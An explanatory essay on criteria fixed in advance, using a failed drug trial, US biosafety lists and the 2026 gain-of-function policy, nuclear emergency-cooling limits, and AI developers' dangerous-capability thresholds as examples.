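# Criteria fixed in advance in biosafety, nuclear licensing, clinical trials and AI

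## What does it mean to fix a criterion in advance and apply it as written?

A pre-specified criterion is a test and a pass mark that someone writes down before the evidence exists. Fields where mistakes are dangerous or expensive rely on such criteria. Biosafety officials sort microbes and laboratories into numbered classes, nuclear regulators list the accidents a reactor must withstand, and drug companies name the result that will count as success before they see any patient data. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written similar criteria for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They borrowed some of these ideas directly from the older fields. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) traces the safety levels of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to laboratory biosafety levels.

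On 23 February 2026, Gossamer Bio (2026) reported the result of PROSERA, a trial of its drug seralutinib in 390 people with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and often fatal disease of the arteries of the lungs. The trial's primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance to determine its success, was how far patients could walk in six minutes after 24 weeks. The company could claim success only if the p-value (roughly, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing) was below 0.025. Patients on the drug gained about 13 metres more than patients on placebo, but the p-value was 0.032, so the trial failed by the company's own rule.

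The next day, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. It admitted to a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds. Gossamer's investors, by contrast, got a definite answer, though it was bad news.

### The six parts of a criterion

A criterion has six parts, and it can be precise in one and vague in another. Schuett and colleagues' everyday example of a rule, a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, can illustrate all six.

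| Part | What the text has to settle | The speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | Which thing or act the criterion covers | A car on a motorway |
| Measure | What counts as evidence about it | Its speed, as a speed camera reads it |
| Cut-off | Where pass ends and fail begins | 70 miles per hour |
| Judge | Who compares the evidence with the cut-off | The police, or a court if the driver objects |
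| Consequence | What happens on each side of the line | A penalty above it, nothing below it |
| Procedure for changing the text | Who may rewrite the other parts, and when | The authority that makes traffic law amends it in public, for future journeys |

Speed here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm that matters, which is people dying in crashes. The limit is also a trigger, because a stated action follows once a car passes 70.

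The drug trial and the AI policies differ most visibly in their cut-offs. PROSERA's cut-off was a number. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, compares the members' criteria for biological weapons as of May 2025. All of these criteria use a word instead of a number, requiring the model to give "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. Each developer then has to decide how much help that is. If it decides only after the test results are in, part of the criterion was set after the evidence, even if the document was written before.

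### "Applied as written", and three other outcomes

A judge applies a criterion as written when the decision follows from the text and the evidence, and the judge neither changes the text nor reconsiders what it should have been. If the speed limit is 70 and a camera records a driver at 78, the driver is fined. A criterion can include exceptions if they were in the text beforehand, so an ambulance can do 90 if the rule already exempts ambulances.

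This differs from a case where the text changes first. If the authority raises the limit to 80 on Monday, a driver who does 78 on Tuesday hasn't broken it. There may be good reasons for such a change. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American rocket launches, where the industry once had a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which simplified licensing and left the total about the same. It matters how much the people making the change already know about the case it will decide. Two of Anthropic's changes to its own text differed considerably in how much they altered. It restructured its policy before its models reached the higher levels, partly because, it said, a single company would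 find the requirements at those levels very hard to meet. In April, Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for AI research ability after readers found it unclear, and described the edit as minor.

Someone may also act as a precaution, without determining whether a criterion has been met. If a speed camera is broken and the police suspect that people are speeding, they may send out a patrol car to slow the traffic down. Anthropic did much the same when it put safeguards in place for models that might or might not have passed its thresholds. This can be sensible, and the public may be just as safe as if the criterion had worked. But nobody has established whether the model passed the threshold, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking other companies to act. A criterion could, however, have "we cannot rule it out" as its cut-off, and then adopting safeguards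 when in doubt would be applying the criterion as written. So one has to check the wording before calling something a precaution.

The remaining possibility is an override, in which whoever applies the criterion accepts the finding but sets aside the consequence. For example, the police officer reads 78 on the camera, agrees that 78 is over the limit, and waves the driver on because the passenger is in labour.

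Despite the trial's result, Gossamer Bio applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2026 for approval of seralutinib. According to Gossamer Bio (2026), the agency had called the degree of statistical significance and the size of the effect "review issues rather than filing issues", meaning that it would weigh them during its review. The FDA has since accepted the application for review and is due to decide by 17 September 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts Gossamer Bio's seralutinib NDA for PAH* (2026), a machine-written and possibly inaccurate summary of a company filing.

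FDA approval of the drug would not override the trial's criterion. That criterion applied only to the trial, and its consequence has already taken effect. PROSERA counts as a miss, and Gossamer cannot claim statistical significance for the secondary outcomes either. The FDA will judge the drug on a wider body of evidence that includes an earlier trial. By contrast, declaring PROSERA a success because its p-value of 0.032 is below the more familiar 0.05 would change the criterion after the data were in.

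A criterion can be fixed in advance and applied exactly as written and still be a bad one. Schuett and colleagues call a rule under-inclusive when it misses cases that need regulating and over-inclusive when it catches cases that do not, and they think rules are often one or the other. A speed limit can be both. It allows a driver to do 65 in thick fog, which may kill someone, and it penalizes a driver who does 75 on an empty road in good weather.

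### Why anyone binds themselves in advance

The main reason to fix a criterion in advance is that people reinterpret results they do not like. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that a limit set in advance prevents this. Gossamer reported plainly that its trial had missed the 0.025 threshold, but its chief executive, Faheem Hasnain, said the same day that the result "still clears the traditional 0.05 p-value". He also pointed to the 234 patients at higher risk, who gained 20 metres with a p-value of 0.0207. The company had named that subgroup in advance, but the trial's success did not depend on it. By July, its chief financial officer was citing recent FDA statements that 0.05 is acceptable for rare diseases, according to BioSpace's *Gossamer regains rights to lung disease asset from Chiesi*. He may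 be right about the FDA, but both executives had a company to keep in business, and readers can discount their arguments only because the 0.025 threshold was set beforehand.

Pressure also comes from inside an organisation, where more people push for a launch date than for a safeguard. Anthropic hoped that its policy would act as an "internal forcing function" by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and it says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. This is the company's own account, though it is plausible.

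A rule is also predictable for the people it governs. A driver knows before setting off what a speed limit of 70 means. Schuett and colleagues add that regulators can usually check compliance with a rule more easily and cheaply, because they do not have to argue each case afresh.

Fixing a limit in advance does not remove the temptation altogether, because a company that can no longer dispute the limit has more reason to dispute the risk estimate compared with it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this problem, since a fixed limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to split an estimate into steps and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring materials, and so on through to releasing the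 agent.

The other problems come from writing the text early. Rules for a new technology go out of date and need frequent revision, which can be slow. People may follow a rule mechanically, or pass its test while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the test and exceeded them on the road. Nobody can write a cut-off for something they have not imagined. Anthropic left the upper levels of its original policy largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. That was candid, but a judge has no criterion to apply where a level is undefined.

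### Rules and principles

Regulators who fear these drawbacks can tell people to "drive at a reasonable speed" instead of "no faster than 70". Schuett and colleagues call the numerical limit a rule and the reasonable-speed requirement a principle. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, whereas a principle is interpreted later by the people who must follow it, and a regulator then judges case by case whether their conduct was consistent with it. British financial firms, for instance, must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business.

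A principle is therefore also written in advance, but it includes only some of the six parts. The driver knows the object and perhaps the judge, while the measure and the cut-off are not specified. A regulator can adopt a principle before anyone knows what good conduct looks like, and can leave the details to the firms, which often have more expertise. But principles provide less certainty, cost more to enforce and leave more room for arbitrary decisions.

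Most regulation lies between rules and principles. Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation start near the principles end and probably become more rule-based over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to draft detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which on its own would be a reason for stricter rules, so they recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties from the beginning. Without that oversight, the case for starting with principles is much weaker.

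A requirement can look like a complete rule but lack a cut-off. One of their sample rules would oblige developers to evaluate a frontier AI system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A regulator could easily check whether a developer had run the tests. But the rule sets no cut-off for the results, so a developer could comply in full, find something alarming and still release the model.

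### Thresholds for AI

General-purpose AI means a model that people can use for many tasks, including some its developer did not plan for, and "frontier" AI means the most capable models of this kind. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help someone do it. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions, and in others experts probe the model for dangerous answers.

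Evaluators can also measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. The result depends on what other resources the comparison assumes people have. In the May 2025 versions that Frontier Model Forum collected, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. Fixing the year keeps the standard from changing as ordinary tools improve, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

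Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to try to bring out a model's full ability. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers put little effort into elicitation.

Developers could base their criterion on harm itself by setting a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues define as a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might require that a model not raise the probability of a cyberattack costing X dollars by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards. As of May 2025, Anthropic's capability thresholds included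 the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A threshold's name can be misleading. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because they contain no probabilities or amounts of harm.

A criterion for AI models can be based on risk, which is hard to estimate, or on a proxy that can be measured somewhat better. How much harm a model does depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, and there are few past incidents from which to estimate these other factors. Capability is easier to test, but it is only a proxy for risk. The amount of computation used to train a model is even easier to measure but is a worse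 proxy, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

They recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable (the risk threshold), then map the routes by which a model could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model. For now, they would let the risk threshold inform these decisions but not determine them, because the risk estimates are too unreliable. A company might find, on its own figures, that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, and still keep the threshold because it has good reason to distrust the figures.

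## How do biosafety rules use lists of agents, and why is US policy moving away from them?

Biosafety is the practices that stop laboratory microbes from infecting staff or escaping the building. Biosecurity protects those microbes from thieves and attackers. US rules for both have long relied on lists of named agents, which include bacteria, viruses, fungi, parasites and, in some rules, toxins. Names are convenient for rules because a laboratory usually knows which agents it has. But scientists can change an agent without changing its name, and unlisted agents also emerge naturally. In July 2026 the US government stopped using lists of agents to decide which of the riskiest experiments it will fund, though it still uses them for much else.

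### Two scales with the same numbers

Biosafety rules classify microbes by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level (BSL). Both scales run from 1 to 4, so people often confuse them. The risk groups come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, which list agents by group in an appendix. The biosafety levels, on which Anthropic modeled its safety levels, come from the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The descriptions below mostly follow the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

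| Number | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No known disease in healthy adults | Open benches and standard practices |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious, often with a vaccine or treatment | Restricted access during work; a safety cabinet for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease, perhaps with a vaccine or treatment | Special engineering, for agents that can kill when people inhale them |
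| 4 | Serious or lethal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment | The strictest training and access control, for exotic agents that are often fatal |

Officials place an agent in a group by considering how ill it makes people, how often it kills, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect someone. They also consider whether people are immune, whether medicines exist and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals. These criteria appear in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. Officials classify agents by the risk to a healthy adult, so the group can understate the danger to someone who is pregnant or has a weak immune system.

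The laboratory's institution then chooses a biosafety level for each experiment, in consultation with the lead scientist. It has to assess both the agent and what the staff will do with it. Needles, animals, large volumes and anything that puts the agent into the air add risk. Work on a risk group 3 agent is often done at BSL-3, but the level can be higher or lower, and NIH calls risk groups and biosafety levels "related but not equivalent".

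Influenza shows the two steps at work. A flu virus carries its genes on eight separate segments, and a laboratory can build a new virus by mixing segments from different strains. Suppose it wants five segments from a strain in risk group 2 and three from a strain in risk group 3. It first looks up the two parents. It then applies a rule in NIH's draft, under which the strain that supplies most of the segments determines the containment, so this virus goes to BSL-2. (Four segments from each would leave no majority, and the draft has no rule for a tie.)

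The answer changes if the three segments come from highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu. NIH's draft has special rules for the main lineage of that virus, the 1918 pandemic flu and the H2N2 strain that infected people from 1957 to 1968. A flu virus with even one gene from any of these needs enhanced BSL-3, and the laboratory must have a health plan for its staff. The institution's biosafety committee can add further precautions if it thinks the procedure needs them. When a laboratory has weakened a risk group 3 agent, the committee can ask for a lower containment level, but NIH must approve the first such request.

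The first step is therefore a lookup, and the second is mostly judgement, with a few fixed minimums. Practitioners complain about both. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, sent NIH a selection of comments from surveys of people who do this work. One veteran wrote that "Risk Groups DO NOT equal Biosafety Level" and that people now treat them as interchangeable. Another saw "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" among institutions that may, in theory, be working with the same agents. The comments are anonymous and don't show how often laboratories pick the wrong level, but the second complaint is unsurprising when hundreds of local committees each make their own judgement.

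### The list that has the force of law

Most US biosafety rules bind only laboratories that accept government funding. NIH makes its Guidelines a condition of funding, and some agencies do the same with the BMBL. Generally, neither applies to a privately funded laboratory.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls the Federal Select Agent Program a "partial exception". The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program and keep a list of agents and toxins they consider a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The law requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent or toxin to register, regardless of who funds the work. Registration involves federal background investigations, compulsory training and federal review of certain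 restricted experiments.

| Instrument | What brings work under it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Engineered genetic material, at an institution with NIH funding for such research | Condition of NIH funding |
| BMBL | Infectious or otherwise hazardous biological material | Guidance, which some agencies make a condition of grants |
| Select agent list | A listed agent or toxin | Law, with penalties |
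| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | What the experiment may produce and the harm that could follow | Condition of federal funding |

It makes sense that legal penalties are attached to the rule that depends on an agent's name, because a judge can apply that rule as written. A laboratory can find out whether it has to register by comparing its inventory with the list before it does any experiment. Two inspectors who make the same comparison should get the same answer, and neither has to predict anything. Officials had to use judgement to decide what to list, but the people who apply the list do not have to repeat that judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the register included 187 organisations with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories in 2022. The list is therefore in wide use, though these figures do not include laboratories that should have registered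 and did not.

An agent's name is still a proxy for how it behaves. Officials list an agent because of what it usually does, and the list works as long as the sample in a lab does the same.

### When the name stays the same and the hazard changes

Some agents are missing from a list because they are undiscovered or newly made. In its draft, NIH tells laboratories not to assume that an agent belongs in risk group 1 just because it is not listed in groups 2 to 4. A known agent with a new property is a harder problem.

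In 2011 scientists announced that, in experiments with ferrets, they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Everyone in the field already knew that H5N1 was dangerous. People were alarmed because the laboratory strain, unlike the ordinary virus, could spread this way, and because others might copy the method. Researchers working on the virus voluntarily halted their work. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that a month after they resumed, the government released two documents with new policies for people working with "certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1".

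Those policies were part of a series. A 2012 policy covered "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could use to do harm, and a 2014 policy set out what institutions had to do about it. In 2017 the government added guidance on agents that might cause a pandemic. Officials had by then begun to specify kinds of research as well as agents, but they still worked largely from categories drawn up beforehand. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes the old approach as centred on "designated pathogens or predefined research categories".

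Covid exposed a gap in those categories. Reviewers had concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, such as smallpox and Ebola. The virus that causes Covid kills a small share, but it spreads so easily that it devastated the world. High fatality had seemed a reasonable proxy for pandemic threat, but as a criterion it was under-inclusive, in the sense used earlier. In September 2022 a federal advisory board proposed widening the review to cover pathogens that are less deadly but spread easily, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

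Weeks after the board's draft appeared, Boston University became the next test case. Its scientists had combined parts of different strains of the Covid virus and given the result to mice. The altered virus was less lethal than the original. Headlines nevertheless claimed that the scientists had created a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that the review rules did not cover its study because the federal government had not funded it, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* noted.

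The low lethality does not settle whether the university should have asked first, since a review has to happen before anyone knows the result. The university's defence concerned whether the rule covered this experiment, which is a question about the first part of any criterion, the object judged. It had little to do with how dangerous the virus was, and a longer list of agents would not have answered it. The case is therefore weaker evidence against lists than the H5N1 experiments are, and is better evidence against rules that depend on who funds the research.

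The government overhauled its rules in May 2024. The new policy expanded the number of studies that needed special review, though by less than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduced a report from *Science*. Research on extinct pathogens came under the closest scrutiny, because scientists can now rebuild such agents from their genomes. Institutions with federal life-science money were also to apply similar oversight to work that others paid for, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. But the policy was not due to take effect until 6 May 2025, and President Trump signed an order to replace it that week.

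### From names to consequences

Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. Gain-of-function experiments give an agent a new or stronger ability. The order also directed the White House science office to write guidance ending federal support for such work in countries of concern, such as China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Several experts told *Science* that the order's wording was vague enough to cover studies with little risk and large benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

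The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", and it replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The select agent rules remain in force.

An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

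- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The second condition is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harm from dangerous information can also count. Without this condition, the definition would include much of ordinary microbiology, because "biological agent" here covers any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, and scientists often change what a microbe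 can infect.

Funding depends on how likely the work is to reach one of the seven outcomes. If the risk is "substantial" and the societal harm could follow, the government will not fund the work. If the work only has "the potential" to reach one of the outcomes, it counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent federal body must review it before it can receive money. Work has "the potential" only if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number to separate "non-trivial" from "substantial", and its definitions section does not explain "substantial risk".

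Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether their own proposal meets either definition, after considering risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." If it might, the scientist and an institutional review group of at least five experts weigh the work's risks and benefits. They must also plan changes to the experiment that will keep it out of the banned category. The federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. If it later appears that a funded project may meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

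The H5N1 experiments are an easy case under this test. They aimed to make a dangerous flu virus spread between mammals, which changes both its transmissibility and the species it can infect, and could cause a pandemic. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, also concludes that the policy prohibits such work.

Drug development is a harder case. A company with a new antiviral will often grow a virus in the presence of the drug to see whether resistance appears, because doctors need to know this before they rely on the drug. That experiment seeks resistance, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the virus, the drug and what other treatments exist. The government also says that reviewers should weigh the benefits of work that contributes to medical countermeasures, and that the policy does not prohibit developing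 essential medical products. Sensible reviewers would probably approve most such studies, but they would have to balance benefits against harms and could disagree.

The policy would settle only part of the Boston University dispute. An institution with federal life-science funding must now check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder each year. But the ban applies only to federally funded work, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous work funded by others. Reviewers would also have to decide what to compare a hybrid virus with, since it can be milder than one parent strain and worse than the other.

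For now, the criterion covers organisms but not computer designs. Scientists with federal money may design a new biological agent on a computer, provided that no foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once they plan to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI's effects on biology.

### The case for and against the new test

Wain-Hobson makes the basic argument for the change when he welcomes the separate review of grey areas because "any number of lists can't cover all the possibilities" that the life sciences will produce. This is hard to dispute, since an agent has to be known before it can be listed, and the most concerning experiments create new ones. A test of consequences covers a new agent as soon as it exists, even if nobody has named it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026),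 the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, stressed a different benefit, that the policy is the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies called for closer review of risky work, but this one has the form of a trigger because it states a consequence, prohibition.

Critics object mainly to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that it "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Neither ASM's reaction nor Wain-Hobson's is surprising, since ASM speaks for scientists whose grants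 are at stake and Wain-Hobson has spent years writing against risky virology.

Marc Lipsitch's view is more informative because he wants the government to stop some of this work. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has campaigned for stricter controls since the bird flu experiments. Yet he told *Science* that "the error bars" on how officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He cannot tell from the text which research the policy will stop.

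The penalties could make scientists too cautious. A scientist who wrongly declares an experiment harmless, or fails to notice that it has become dangerous, may lose existing funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, while wrongly declaring it risky leads to paperwork and a delay. Many will therefore declare an experiment risky when in doubt, or choose a different one. But scientists also make the first judgement about their own experiments, so those who badly want to do one may be tempted to declare it harmless. To guard against this, the government requires institutions to certify applications and allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year.

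Much of this could improve with practice, because the review body must write its own criteria and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would give scientists some precedents. But the government adopted the test before settling how reviewers would apply it. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body, and the policy gives two deadlines for their guidance, 17 November (120 days after issue) in one section and mid-January 2027 (180 days) in another. The policy is also unclear about which institutions need a review group. As the CITI Program points out, one passage requires a group only at institutions whose federally funded research may be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding.

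In the meantime, research that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remains on hold, according to the agency's page on the current rules, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the pause to June 2025, so by November 2026 it will have lasted about 17 months. Some of the paused experiments may be ones that no government should fund, but others will turn out to be acceptable and will have been delayed because there was no criterion for judging them.

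### NIH's draft keeps the risk groups, for now

NIH is separately revising its biosafety rules. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. The existing Guidelines still apply, and a final version would take effect six months after it is published.

The draft moves away from lists more cautiously than the July policy does. The current Guidelines cover research with engineered genetic material, so a laboratory studying a dangerous natural microbe can fall outside them. The draft shifts the emphasis from the technique to the hazard, and would also cover toxins, prions and natural microbes that cause human disease. It would count a virus as genetically modified if scientists had changed it by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals, even without gene editing.

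Risk groups would remain the starting point, but NIH intends to move the list of agents out of the policy and into supporting material. It also asks commenters whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for modified agents, or whether laboratories should work from the BMBL's biosafety levels instead. In March, before the draft appeared, ABSA International had already said that it "fully supports" a risk-based framework and wants to keep the risk groups, because people around the world use them as one element of a risk assessment.

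These positions are compatible. ABSA proposes three tiers of oversight, the highest of which would require full committee review. That tier would cover all work on select agents and agents in risk groups 3 and 4, as well as novel or complex procedures, whatever the agent. This seems better than relying on lists or judgement alone, but somebody would still have to decide which procedures count as "novel".

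NIH's draft partly covers agents that have no classification. If an agent is new, emerging or has jumped from animals, and has neither a risk group nor a recommended containment level, the local committee may not approve the research until NIH has set the containment. The draft's definition of a novel agent includes organisms designed with the help of AI. For an organism built from several sources, the laboratory must consider the highest risk group among them and begin by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. Both rules can apply to an agent that nobody foresaw.

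The draft would also relax some controls. Committees now need NIH's approval before they lower the containment for any project, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules. Under the draft, they could decide for themselves about agents in risk group 2, and about agents in groups 3 and 4 if NIH had already approved the same work at a lower containment level. NIH would publish those approvals, in effect turning its case-by-case decisions into a new list that other laboratories could consult.

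Some practitioners want to go back to lookups altogether. One of ABSA's respondents proposed an online tool in which a scientist would enter an agent's properties and receive a mandatory minimum biosafety level. It was meant to end the "negotiation" between scientists and managers, who may prefer a cheaper laboratory. Using properties instead of names would solve the H5N1 problem in principle, but someone would still have to supply the properties, and they can only be predicted for a virus that does not exist yet.

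The July policy does add a new list, meant to keep federal money away from certain foreign partners. Officials will name the countries, institutions and individuals "of concern" and review the entries at least once a year. A grants officer can check a collaborator's name against the list in minutes, and a colleague who repeats the check will get the same result. But nobody can use a list to look up whether an altered virus will spread more easily than its parent, which was the hazard the lists of agents left out.

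## How does nuclear licensing turn imagined accidents into limits?

Regulators can't test a nuclear power plant by wrecking it, so they choose a set of accidents in advance, called design-basis accidents. The company that wants to run the plant has to show by calculation that the plant would withstand them. One of them, the loss of a reactor's cooling water, has had numerical limits in US regulations since 1974, and companies still check their calculations against those limits. But the limits cover only the accidents somebody thought to include, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima both went beyond what the designers had assumed.

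### One broken pipe, five limits

Most power reactors heat water with thousands of thin fuel rods. Each rod is a stack of uranium oxide pellets inside a zirconium alloy tube called the cladding. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces some heat because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If the water escapes, emergency pumps and tanks must replace it before the rods overheat.

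The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its rule on this accident is section 50.46 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The company must assume that a pipe in the cooling circuit breaks. It must analyze breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe, in which the pipe snaps completely and water can escape from both ends. The biggest break isn't always the worst, so the company has to analyze enough breaks to be sure it has found the worst one.

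The company must then also assume that the plant loses power from the grid at the same time, and that one more thing fails, whichever would do the most damage. If the worst extra failure is a diesel generator that will not start, the pumps it powers are lost too, and the remaining pumps have to cool the core. The company may count only on safety-related equipment, which has to meet special quality requirements. The NRC restates these assumptions in its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

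The calculated results must then stay within five limits.

| Calculated result | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hottest point on the cladding | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Deepest oxidation of the cladding | 17% of its original thickness |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Water must still be able to cool it |
| Long-term cooling | An "acceptably low" temperature for as long as the fuel gives off dangerous heat |

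Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam. The reaction corrodes the cladding, produces hydrogen that can explode, and gives off heat that speeds up the reaction. Cladding that has absorbed too much oxygen also becomes brittle, so it may shatter when cold water returns and spill the fuel inside.

The first three limits are numbers, and the drafters carefully defined how to measure them. Most of the passage on oxidation explains how to calculate the 17%. For example, if the model predicts that a tube will burst, the company must also count oxidation inside the tube from the predicted time of the burst. The last two limits are in words, but the fourth is closest to the rule's purpose. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution* (2026) traces how US regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for a core that water can still cool. The 2,200°F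 limit is therefore indirect, but it is based on experiments with heated cladding.

### The limits apply to a calculation

The company compares the limits with the output of an "evaluation model", because nobody will ever measure the temperature in a real test of this accident. The rule defines the model as the computer programs together with every assumption, input and procedure needed to use them. The 2007 safety report for Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, gave a peak of 2,110°F for the worst break, according to an extract on Nuclear Power Blog (2010). That is 90 degrees below the 2,200°F limit.

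That result is only as accurate as the model, so the rule also covers errors in the model. At least once a year, a company must report any error that affects the temperature. If the effects of errors and changes to the model add up to more than 50°F, the company must report them within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The effects are added regardless of direction, so an error that raises the temperature by 30°F and another that lowers it by 30°F count as 60°F. If a correction takes the result over a limit, the company must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

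A company cannot use up its margin unnoticed through a series of small corrections. But when a plant is still under the limit, the NRC has accepted schedules that put off the new analysis for up to four years.

### Two ways to deal with uncertainty

A model's inputs and some of its physics are uncertain, so the original rule required pessimistic assumptions, listed in Appendix K to the NRC's reactor regulations. The company assumes, for instance, that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, and that decaying material gives off 20% more heat than a 1971 industry standard predicted. The company then needs only one calculation for each break, and anyone can compare the result with the 2,200°F limit. But nobody knows how much safety margin these assumptions add, and a plant may have to run at lower power to allow for heat it would never produce.

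In 1988 the NRC began to allow a second method, called best-estimate. The company models the accident as realistically as it can, compares the model with experiments and estimates the remaining uncertainty. It must show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. The regulation does not define this as a number, but the NRC accepts 95% in its guidance, so companies know the threshold before they run their analyses.

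To show this, engineers often pick a value at random from each uncertain input's plausible range, run the model, and record the peak temperature. They repeat this with new values, using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s to work out how many runs under the temperature limit are enough.

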